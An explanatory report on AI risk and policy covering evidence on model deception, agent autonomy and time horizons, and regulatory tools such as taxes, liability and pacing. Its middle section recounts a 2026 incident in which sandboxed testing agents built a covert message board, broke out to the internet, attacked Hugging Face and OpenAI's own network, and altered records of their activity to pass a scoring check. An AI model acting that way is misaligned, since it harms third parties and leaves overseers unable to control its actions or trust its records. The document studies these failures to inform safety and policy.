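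The main conclusion of *Evolving Deception* (2026) is that deception wins once agents evolve, but lying did not always help in the paper's baseline bidding games. Permission to deceive raised the density of GPT-5's lies from 0.64 to 0.78 on the paper's scale, but agents still won less than 12% of the time. Reasoning models told more elaborate lies without winning more often. The best models without extended reasoning won 80% of games when the instructions did not mention deception and 66% when they allowed it.

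### How strong the evidence is

Uuk and colleagues' review, published in October 2026, rates how well the research on loss of control supports its claims. It covers 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

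Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments. Four found weak support for it, two were too flawed to count for much, and one found weak evidence against it. The overall rating, "weakly plausible", describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability estimate. Most of the studies prompted the deception or strongly guided the model towards it. No study in the review, on any subject, did well on whether its findings would hold in real use. The reviewers also favoured influential studies, which probably biased the sample towards striking results.

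The review's cut-off excludes the experiments described above, which improve on the older ones in some respects. DecepEval's paired design shows what an inducement adds, and its agents are not told to lie. But its settings are still artificial, and its definition of deception requires little planning.

Shi and colleagues call deception strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents the deception as a way to advance it, and chooses the misleading output for that reason. A chatbot that falsely says a supplement treats anxiety may lack the facts, may be agreeing with the user, or may be pursuing a longer conversation, and its words would be the same in each case. Their survey of 50 benchmarks found that tests of strategic deception were still at an early stage. Every benchmark tested for made-up content, but only 18% tested for leaving out relevant facts,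 and only three touched on misleading people with true statements. A system skilled at strategic deception might well prefer these last two methods because they are less obvious.

### Taking planning out

None of these experiments removes planning ability from a model and measures what else it loses. The view that this ability is tied to general usefulness therefore rests on an argument and a correlation. The argument is that many useful tasks involve anticipating other people, and the correlation is that the older models that could not deceive were also weaker at most other things. Both are reasonable grounds, but they are weaker than the evidence on hazardous biology, where researchers trained models with and without the material.

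The inclination to deceive is easier to change. Threats almost disappeared from some models, and Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors while being more capable, so part of the harm behaves like a by-product. No one has compared two versions of the same model that differ only in honesty, so it is unknown how much useful performance is lost. The gains are also fragile, since deception returned in the next Claude models and every model in DecepEval deceived more when it had a reason to. External checks can reduce a model's opportunity to deceive without changing its ability to plan. Xu and colleagues found less deception in software tasks, where running the code can expose a false claim, than in medicine, law and finance.

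## Acting without supervision

An agent is *autonomous* to the extent that it carries out a task over many steps without a person approving them. Much of an agent's appeal is that nobody has to watch it, but someone needs to watch it when its work can't be tested by running it.

A model's autonomy depends on its competence and on the tools, passwords, running time, and permission to spend money or change files that people give it. A model that loses track of its task after ten steps can do little alone, whatever its owner allows. A company can use the same model as a bookkeeping assistant that only drafts payments or as one that also sends them. Only the second can empty the account, and the company can withdraw that power in a minute by cancelling a password.

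If an agent isn't allowed to act without supervision, people have to spend time checking its work. If a bookkeeping job takes an agent 200 actions and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checking takes 100 minutes. Automation then saves only 20 minutes on a job that a bookkeeper could do in two hours. Checking only the five actions that move money would take two and a half minutes and keep most of the benefit, provided someone knows in advance which five actions matter.

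### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures competence over long tasks with time horizons, as AISI does for cyber tasks, but usually takes the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. It gives the model tools and six tries at each task, then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. In a simple form, the curve is

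P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks under ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would require many more and much shorter tasks, so the ten-minute figure is only an illustration. It shows how far a model with a long horizon may be from the reliability people expect of an unsupervised worker.

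*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a time horizon of about 110 minutes. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. METR then corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth, but the increase between these two models is still roughly fourfold. In May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

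Time horizons and general capability have both risen for years, so they would correlate even if they were unrelated. The causes of the growth in horizons are stronger evidence of a link. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes that growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use. Customers want all of these for ordinary work, and no developer could remove them and still have a good product.

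The measure has limits, some of which METR lists itself. A 16-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run alone, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less robust data to look at other kinds of work, such as driving and using ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels.

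### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The most active model was an unreleased research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own exercise in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. The sandboxes had no internet access, but they could reach a shared, internet-connected service that supplied software packages.

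OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. From May, during training, agents left notes for one another in the shared service, which became an improvised message board. They also exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet.
2. In early July, the agents' heavy use of the service made it crash. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages.
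3. Agents that were stuck on their exercises began searching outside systems for help. On 10 July, one found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts that were publicly exposed on the internet, and shared them.
4. Over the next three days, agents combined the credentials with previously unknown flaws, ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data.
5. Until 19 July, agents also broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert that day finally led to an investigation.

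METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they identified about 1,200 agents that had together sent some 70,000 messages on the message board, and 700 that had joined the attack.

No person told the agents to attack anyone, and their reasoning shows no hostility to Hugging Face. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the expected answers through a shortcut, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked, though OpenAI's version made no such check. Some agents also altered the records of their own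 activity, a kind of deception like that in the last section.

The agents' competence and the power granted to them both contributed to the attack. They could find previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI gave some of them far more room to reason than its customers get. The agents that reasoned longest were the main drivers of the attack. Permission limits also failed. One agent stopped because Hugging Face lay outside its task, then carried on when another agent posted "GO", which it took for authorisation. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

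People could have stopped it earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

### What OpenAI restricted afterwards

Most of OpenAI's response withdrew things it had granted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its later updates describe these restrictions:

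| Restriction | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | OpenAI reviewed each workload before restarting it, and many involving its next model, Astra, were still paused in mid-August |
| Paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release | two weeks |
| Held back the largest planned training run | until 28 August |
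| Isolated research machines from each other and from the internet | substantial engineering work |
| Required automatic monitoring whenever models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above use tools in training or tests | about 20% of the computing power of the monitored runs |

In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026), experts estimate that computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the delays probably cost more. If a third of a company's computing power goes to runs that need monitoring, and monitoring adds 20% to the computing those runs use, the company's total computing use rises by about 7%.

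The monitoring programs read the model's reasoning and actions and page staff if they find something dangerous. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that the alert is false before they are expected to pause the run. In that hour, an agent working four times as fast as a human expert could do four hours of the expert's work. OpenAI says it eventually wants systems that shut down severe cases automatically.

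OpenAI tested afterwards how much its ordinary safeguards would have helped. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT lowered its tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of up to 100 or more. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That result probably overstates how well monitoring would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Still, both results suggest that much of the danger came from conditions OpenAI chose for the tests.

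Training can also change how readily a model breaks out of its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that used the hardest exercises and placed tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs. Astra, a more capable model, never did, and it still solved some exercises honestly. This was the company's own test and covered only one kind of temptation, so it is weak evidence about other kinds. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI later disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

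OpenAI warns that Astra's new checks may also slow, pause or stop customers' legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks, for which autonomy is most valuable.

### Systems that answer but do not act

Some researchers would rather not build autonomous systems. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. Its *world model* generates theories that could explain the observed data, and its inference system uses those theories to calculate the probability of each answer to a question. If asked whether a drug will lower blood pressure, the system would weigh the possible explanations of the trial data and return a probability.

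Bengio and his colleagues describe agency as requiring intelligence, goals, and the means to act. Removing any one should prevent agency, but they restrict both goals and means in case one restriction fails. Their proposed system has no lasting aims, and its only "action" is to calculate a probability. They don't restrict its intelligence, so on their account a developer could have a system that is competent but not autonomous.

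They also suggest a way to use the system without giving up agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and a simple rule could block the action if the estimate is too high. If wrongly blocking an action costs $100 and the harm would cost $1 million, the rule should block any action with a probability of harm above 1 in 10,000. Probabilities that small are hard to estimate accurately. The 2025 paper proposes a design but does not measure how such a system would perform against an agent built with the same resources.

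Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, makes a related argument in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He takes the initials of "artificial general intelligence" to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he argues that the danger lies in systems high in all three, because they could replace people wholesale and escape human control. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly intelligent but narrow and passive, while a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre thinks society could get most of the benefits of AI from systems like these and should not build ones that combine all three.

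Autonomy looks like the easiest of the three properties to give up. A developer who gives up generality needs a separate system for each job, and one who gives up intelligence gets a worse product everywhere. A developer who gives up autonomy only needs someone to carry out the system's answers. Aguirre's scheme therefore depends a great deal on whether a general, intelligent system can stay passive.

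### Why tools turn into agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by Gwern Branwen, argues in part that firms with AI agents will beat firms with AI tools, because a system that acts by itself saves its owner's time and reacts faster than one that waits for a person.

Choosing its own actions also helps a system think, because it can decide which data to look at, how long to work on a question and which outside source to consult. A system that can run a search, test its own code and review its mistakes should give better answers than one that can only reply. If so, removing autonomy also makes the system somewhat less intelligent, and the harm is harder to separate from general capability than the bookkeeping example suggests. The growth of time horizons is consistent with this, since better tool use is one of its causes.

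Turning a good predictor into an agent also takes little work:

1. Describe the goal and the present situation to the system.
2. Ask which of several possible actions is most likely to reach the goal.
3. Carry out that action with a short program.
4. Report the result back and ask again.

The system still only answers questions, but together with the program it behaves like an agent. Bengio and his colleagues accept that people could deliberately modify a Scientist AI in this way and that agency might also emerge unintentionally, and they discuss ways to reduce both risks. A company that keeps its predictor on its own servers can refuse to answer such a series of questions if it recognises them, but nobody can do that for a model that anyone can download.

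Gwern's two arguments are not equally strong. Choosing which data to read requires freedom inside a closed system but not the power to send emails or payments. In principle, a developer could allow the agency that improves thinking and withhold the agency that affects other people. The July incident shows how hard it can be to keep such a system closed, because OpenAI had meant its sandboxes to allow the first kind of agency and prevent the second.

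The market has so far gone largely the way he expected. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by more than 100 contributors, reports that companies released many more agents in 2025 and that agents became more autonomous (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It also reports that doubts about reliability and security are holding customers back. That is some evidence against a simple race towards the most autonomous product, since a firm that cannot trust an agent with its accounts will pay for supervision. But those doubts will fade as agents become more reliable, and reliability is improving quickly.

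### Power that people grant and power that agents take

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the danger lies in a system's power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, rather than in capability itself. A more capable system may gain more power, and a powerful system may escape control. Writers who expect superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they rely on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit what power systems gain.

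Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their methods from older kinds of engineering. Under *least privilege*, a system gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set limit, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every step, because either the person would start approving steps without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. If they are right, much of the risk from autonomy is a by-product, since a company can restrict a model's access without removing any of its knowledge.

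The incident partly supports them. The agents got out through a shared service whose internet connection their exercises did not need. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in a second essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. Many security professionals go further and blame plain negligence.

Other parts of the first essay fit these events less well. It located the risks of AI mainly in deployment, when people put systems to use, but OpenAI's agents broke out during development. It predicted that a company would notice bad behaviour in minor settings before trusting a system with more, but OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and the tests went on. The essay also argued that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in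 the open world. OpenAI's agents were ineffective, gaining nothing on the test, but they were also dangerous, because they broke into another company.

OpenAI never granted the agents internet access. But a system's power includes what it can obtain for itself as well as what people give it, and more generally capable systems can obtain more because they are better at finding flaws. Running many agents adds to the risk. If each of 1,200 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way out, there is a 70% chance that at least one will. At 0.5% each, the chance is 99.8%. Once the agents can exchange messages, one that finds a way out can tell all the others how to do it.

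Limits on power can therefore separate risk from capability, but the limits have to get stronger as the models do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the second essay, where they say that controlling agents is not a solved problem and call for investment in better methods, usable tools and organisations that will adopt them.

### Whether competition lets the limits stand

Narayanan and Kapoor think races to cut corners on safety are common and can be fixed. The steamboat, mining and meat-packing industries all had such races, which ended when regulators made companies bear the cost of accidents. Among self-driving car firms, the careful Waymo has outlasted the more aggressive Cruise. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media did not follow this pattern, partly because it is hard to prove which product caused which harm.

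The proposal to make companies liable for what their AI agents do depends on tracing an attack to its source. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to Forlini, OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, and only on 20 July found evidence in its own systems that its agents were responsible. A company that kept poorer records, or preferred not to look, might never have been identified. Traceable identity for agents is one of the ten principles in the Singapore Consensus, and liability would be much weaker without it.

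The companies' record is mixed. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Six months later OpenAI slowed down, in what may have been the first case of a leading developer holding back its own model over cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI had just suffered a public embarrassment, and it restarted its largest run within weeks. A company's willingness to accept a short pause is weak evidence that it would accept a permanent handicap.

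The risks of autonomy are thus only partly tied to general capability. People can withdraw tools, permissions and running time without making the model any less capable, but this means more human work, slower research and, for OpenAI, about a fifth more computing on the runs it monitors. The evidence that such limits prevent harm is one serious incident and tests that OpenAI ran on itself afterwards. Customers are paying for competence over long tasks, and nobody has shown how to keep it out of a useful general model. As that competence grows, agents get better at obtaining access that nobody gave them, so restrictions that worked for one model need testing again with the next.

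## What the sorting changes for policy

A government can regulate a harm directly, such as by charging for each tonne of carbon emitted, or regulate the activity that causes it, such as by limiting how many data centres companies build. Direct regulation suits most by-product harms. For risks tied to general capability, governments can limit the useful activity or who takes part in it, make companies pay for damage, or help potential victims protect themselves.

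### A worked example

Suppose an AI service runs at scale q, where q = 1 means that it serves everyone who wants it. Users gain 100q, and other people suffer harm of 150q². Harm therefore rises faster than use, perhaps because a bigger service attracts more skilled criminals. The net value is

V(q) = 100q − 150q²

At full scale the net value is −50, so people as a whole would be better off without the service. The net value is highest at one-third of full scale, where 300q = 100 and a little more use adds as much harm as benefit. The benefit there is 33.3 and the harm is 16.7, which leaves a net value of 16.7. If a filter that costs 4 removes 90% of the harm, the net value at full scale is 100 − 15 − 4 = 81.

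The filter helps only if the company installs it. Suppose the company keeps the whole benefit and ignores harm to others unless a rule makes it pay:

| Rule | What the company does | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| None | full scale, no filter | −50 |
| Tax of 50 per unit of scale | full scale, no filter | −50 |
| Cap at one-third of full scale | one-third scale, no filter | 16.7 |
| Tax of 1 per unit of harm | full scale, with filter | 81 |

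The filter doesn't lower a tax on scale or loosen a cap, so neither rule gives the company a reason to buy it. Under the tax on harm, the company keeps 81 with the filter and 16.7 without it.

If no filter exists, the tax on harm and the cap both lead to one-third scale. The better choice then depends on what the regulator can find out and whether the company could pay the tax. The regulator has to estimate the harm in advance to set the cap, or measure it afterwards to collect the tax.

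### Harms that suit a tax

According to Faivre and Cen, a tax can change behaviour only if the government can measure what it taxes and the taxpayer can reduce it. Electricity and water meet both conditions, since utilities already meter them and better chips or cooling can lower their use. Tariffs can work the same way. Ohio's, for example, charges data centres for power capacity they reserve but don't use.

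A tax on tokens would cover AI use but miss most of the training of new models. A tax on rented computing would cover training too, but large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. A tax on the electricity and water that data centres use would cover both use and training, including in companies' own data centres, though companies might move to places without the tax. A single national rate would also misprice water, because using a litre does more damage in a dry district than in a wet one.

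Some by-product harms don't suit a tax. Faivre and Cen consider discrimination and loss of privacy poor candidates for one, partly because they are hard to measure but mainly because a price implies that some amount of violation is acceptable. A lender could keep making unfair refusals as long as the profit from them exceeded the tax. Much of the bias in the health-care algorithm was removable, but the right remedy was a rule requiring the fairer version, such as the legal test of less discriminatory alternatives.

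Taxes are weakest against entangled risks. Faivre and Cen discuss a windfall tax on the largest developers, whose models can help with both medicine and weapons. The tax would take money from the companies that gain most, but it would apply equally to profits from good and bad uses, so a developer would save nothing by making its model less dangerous. They also discuss lower rates for companies whose models do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that companies could score well without reducing the risk much. A tax break tied to TruthfulQA, for example, would mostly reward companies for building more capable models, because scores on it rose closely with general capability in the 2024 study of safety tests.

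Even a poorly targeted tax can fund oversight. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the United States government, received up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, which is within the range experts gave for the computing costs of OpenAI's investigation into the July break-in. Taxes are also easier to pass in the United States than most other laws, because Congress can approve them by a simple majority through budget reconciliation.

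### What is left for entangled risks

When a company can't separate the harm from the service, the main instruments act on the people and systems around the model:

| Instrument | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | exploiting software flaws, advanced biology | fails if someone copies the model |
| Limits on permissions | agents that act without supervision | costs human time, and capable agents may get around it |
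| Limits on scale or pace | risks that nobody can yet remove or gate | gives up useful services along with the risk |
| Liability | damage that victims can trace to a company | a company cannot pay for more harm than it can afford |
| Defences outside the model | software repairs, checks on orders for genetic material | other people have to pay for them and act in time |

Defences outside the model have an advantage over the rest of the list because they still work when the model is in the wrong hands. Once a hospital patches a flaw, it is safe from that flaw whether the attacker uses a commercial model, a stolen one or an open-weight one from another country. In the safety-engineering equation, defences outside the model lower vulnerability, while access limits lower exposure. These defences are also useful to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, since software with fewer flaws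 is worth having anyway.

Tiered access, as Anthropic offers for cybersecurity, places little burden on ordinary users, so it is usually worth trying before a cap on scale. The case for a cap is strongest when the provider can't tell harmful users from honest ones, or when the danger comes from the system itself.

### Technologies whose damage grows with their productivity

Economists have begun to model the entangled case. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, in which case some sectors that have switched can't go back. They assume that the damage from these uses is proportional to the new technology's productivity, to represent risk and usefulness coming from the same ability.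 Their example is disinformation, which does more damage when AI writes better.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In one numerical illustration, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%.

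A sector should switch when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the productivity of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector, so the left side is the extra output the sector would get now. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Their product is the yearly risk of getting stuck. The bracket is the loss from getting stuck, where δ is the damage per unit of productivity, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the two technologies.

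When damage exceeds output, faster improvement (a higher growth rate g_N) makes it more important to avoid getting stuck, so society should adopt the technology more slowly. With a discount rate of 4% and growth of 2.6%, the present value of permanent damage is 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times one year's damage. With growth of 3.8%, it is 500 times. In the illustration, where damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and half of the sectors get stuck, full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

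The result reverses for sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, so faster improvement should speed up adoption there. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or anything else can prevent misuse. A working filter would do this by lowering δ. The same progress in AI can therefore justify faster adoption in one sector and more caution in another, depending on how much of the harm can be removed.

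The 40 and 60 years are illustrations that depend heavily on growth rates being close to the discount rate. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, as in work by the economist Joshua Gans, faster adoption may be better, especially when it is reversible.

Companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this. A single tax for all sectors delays everyone but can't change the order in which they adopt, so a social media platform that profits from disinformation could still be among the first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a *regulatory sandbox*, which lets low-risk sectors choose freely and bars the most dangerous uses until people know more. This requires the regulator to know which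 uses are the most dangerous, but not exactly how much damage they would do.

### Why liability is not enough

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine making developers pay. In their model, a developer chooses how far a new algorithm departs from existing ones. A bigger departure brings more benefit but more uncertainty about side effects. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone at once or test it on a small group first.

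Because the developer bears only its own share of the harm to society, it would release some algorithms that the regulator would test. These fall between the very safe algorithms, which both would release, and the very uncertain ones, which both would test. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore think that banning only the most dangerous systems would not be enough.

In theory, a tax equal to the damage would correct the developer's choice if the developer could always pay it. Suppose a release earns 50 and has a 10% chance of causing damage of 1,000. The expected damage is 100, so society should not want the release. But if the developer can lose no more than the 50 it earned, its expected payment is only 5, and it goes ahead.

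Charging the expected 100 in advance would stop the release, but someone has to set the chance at 10%. A developer that thinks the chance is 1% will say the charge is ten times too high. To correct for such differences, the regulator would need to know what the developer really believes, but under the tax that Guerreiro and colleagues derive, a developer can pay less by claiming to be pessimistic.

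Liability and taxes work much better for by-products such as carbon, because the damage from each kilowatt-hour is small, meters record the use, and the company can afford the bill. They fail mainly when damage is rare, very large and disputed, which describes most of the risks tied to general capability.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend requiring tests before deciding whether to approve an algorithm, much as regulators do with new medicines. Testing doesn't always reduce innovation. In one of their numerical examples, the developer chooses an innovation level of 0.6. A planner who had to release the algorithm to everyone at once would choose only 0.16, but one who could test it first, with the option to withdraw it, would choose 10.7.

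That example assumes the test fully reveals the harm. Tests of AI models often don't, partly because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Approval after testing therefore works better for harms that show up in a small trial than for those that appear only when a model has a strong incentive to cheat. Governments would also need far more computing power and expertise. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a count in which industry had developed 71 large AI models on its own and governments only 2.

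### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has different rules for the two kinds of harm, although it doesn't use these terms. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant effect on the EU market. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A harm that does not come from a model's capabilities, such as the carbon emitted to generate its electricity, is not a systemic risk under this definition, however large it is.

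The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Its energy requirements are much lighter. Under Annex XI, developers of general-purpose models must document the models' known or estimated energy consumption, regardless of how capable the models are, though developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The Act doesn't limit the energy a model may use or the emissions it may cause.

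The EU is roughly right to handle AI's energy use through its emissions trading system and the risks of capable models through the AI Act. Energy use is easy to measure, and power stations already pay for their carbon under the trading system, so a second limit in the Act would add little. The risks of capable models are harder to price, and the Act leaves developers some freedom in how they reduce them.

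The Act regulates hiring and lending software according to its use. It classes these uses as high-risk, and once those rules apply, developers will have to examine their data for bias. Acemoglu and Lensman think their results support regulating by use.

The definition of systemic risk works less well for harms that don't closely follow general capability. A small model tuned for persuasion can be as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, yet it would fall far below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may also redesign their systems to stay just under a size limit. The threshold is still a useful first filter because compute is easy to count before anyone tests the model, but it can't identify every dangerous model.

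### Two sorting errors

A regulator can wrongly treat an entangled risk as removable. In the worked example, suppose the regulator lets the service run at full scale with the filter, but the filter doesn't work. The net value is then 100 − 150 − 4 = −54, which is 70.7 worse than running at one-third scale. The regulator also has less reason to look for the problem, because it believes it has solved it.

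The regulator can also wrongly treat a removable harm as entangled. If it caps the service at one-third scale when the filter would have worked, society gets 16.7 instead of 81, a loss of 64.3.

If p is the probability that the filter works, full scale with the filter has an expected value of 81p − 54(1 − p), which exceeds the 16.7 for one-third scale without it when p is above 52%. The regulator can also let the company try the filter at one-third scale first, where the service is worth 27.7 if the filter works and 12.7 if it doesn't. At even odds, this trial has an expected value of 20.2, compared with 13.5 for full scale with the filter and 16.7 for one-third scale without it. Afterwards, the regulator also knows whether to lift the cap.

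The two losses look similar in size only because the example covers a single year. A regulator that sets a cap too low can raise it the next year, but nobody can recall an open-weight model or reverse an epidemic. When failure would be permanent, a claim that a harm is removable needs much stronger evidence than 52%.

Both errors occur in practice. A regulator who tested the unlearning method RMU only with direct questions would probably have approved it, although other kinds of question recovered the facts it was meant to remove. Conversely, a hospital could have accepted the health-care algorithm's racial gap as necessary for accurate predictions, although changing what the algorithm predicted removed most of the gap.

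Companies can gain from misclassifying a harm in either direction. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to say that its safeguards remove the danger, and one that wants to avoid an expense has a reason to say that the harm is unavoidable. Regulators should therefore require the same before-and-after tests to support either claim.

### Data-centre pauses and the shared supply of compute

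A rule that targets a by-product can also slow capability gains if it restricts something both depend on. The best example is a pause on building data centres. According to an essay in Resources, a magazine on energy and environmental policy, more than a dozen American states have recently considered one, and there is also a federal proposal.

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that voters approved over 40 measures to restrict data centres in the November 2026 elections. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, reports that they approved about 33 of roughly 45, and says that they were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Few seem to have been voting on AI research, but a pause on data centres would affect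 it anyway.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes a developer that uses half of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Its compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of the compute used. If a pause stopped all growth in compute for a year, the developer would have a quarter of the compute it had planned. If it kept the same shares, capability research would run at half the planned speed. Even if it stopped safety research and customer service and used every chip for capability research, that research would reach only 71% of the planned speed.

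Real pauses would have a smaller effect, because companies can build in other states and buy better chips for existing buildings. They would also be a clumsy way to cut emissions or slow AI. They would stop data centres that run on wind as well as those that run on gas, and take compute from safety research and customers as well as from capability research.

Bills that target the costs directly avoid most of this. Crowell & Moring report that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would direct the federal energy regulator to protect households from the costs of supplying data centres. The Senate still has to consider amendments and hold a final vote. A House bill would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. Such laws would make AI more expensive to develop, but they would not stop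 a company willing to pay.

### Proposals to pace frontier development

Some people want to slow the most advanced AI deliberately. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has set out four ways to do it, which Gan summarises:

- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, with all compute going to customers
- minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%
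- a rule that AI research may use only models that are, for example, nine months old
- a ceiling on the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe that each company may create, such as 1% a month, with outside assessors to judge it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly argued that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing.

*Technology Speed Limits* gives a formal reason to limit how fast a technology advances. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator that doesn't know how a company learns about the dangers of its technology or how far the company's interests differ from society's. People can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which risks spreading something that nobody can withdraw, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping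 how far the technology can advance in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in.

The company in the model gains more than its share from success or suffers less than its share from failure, so it usually wants to go too fast. If it still goes slower than the cap, it probably has a reason to wait that is good for society as well. The regulator should therefore cap the company's speed but never penalise it for going slower. However, the model has only one company, and it assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced.

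A slower pace does not automatically make AI safer. Gan distinguishes the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which depends on how far developers go, from the danger of having a model in use, which grows every month. Slowing down leaves the danger of the advance unchanged and adds months of use. The extra time helps only if safety researchers use it to develop protections, such as the filter in the worked example.

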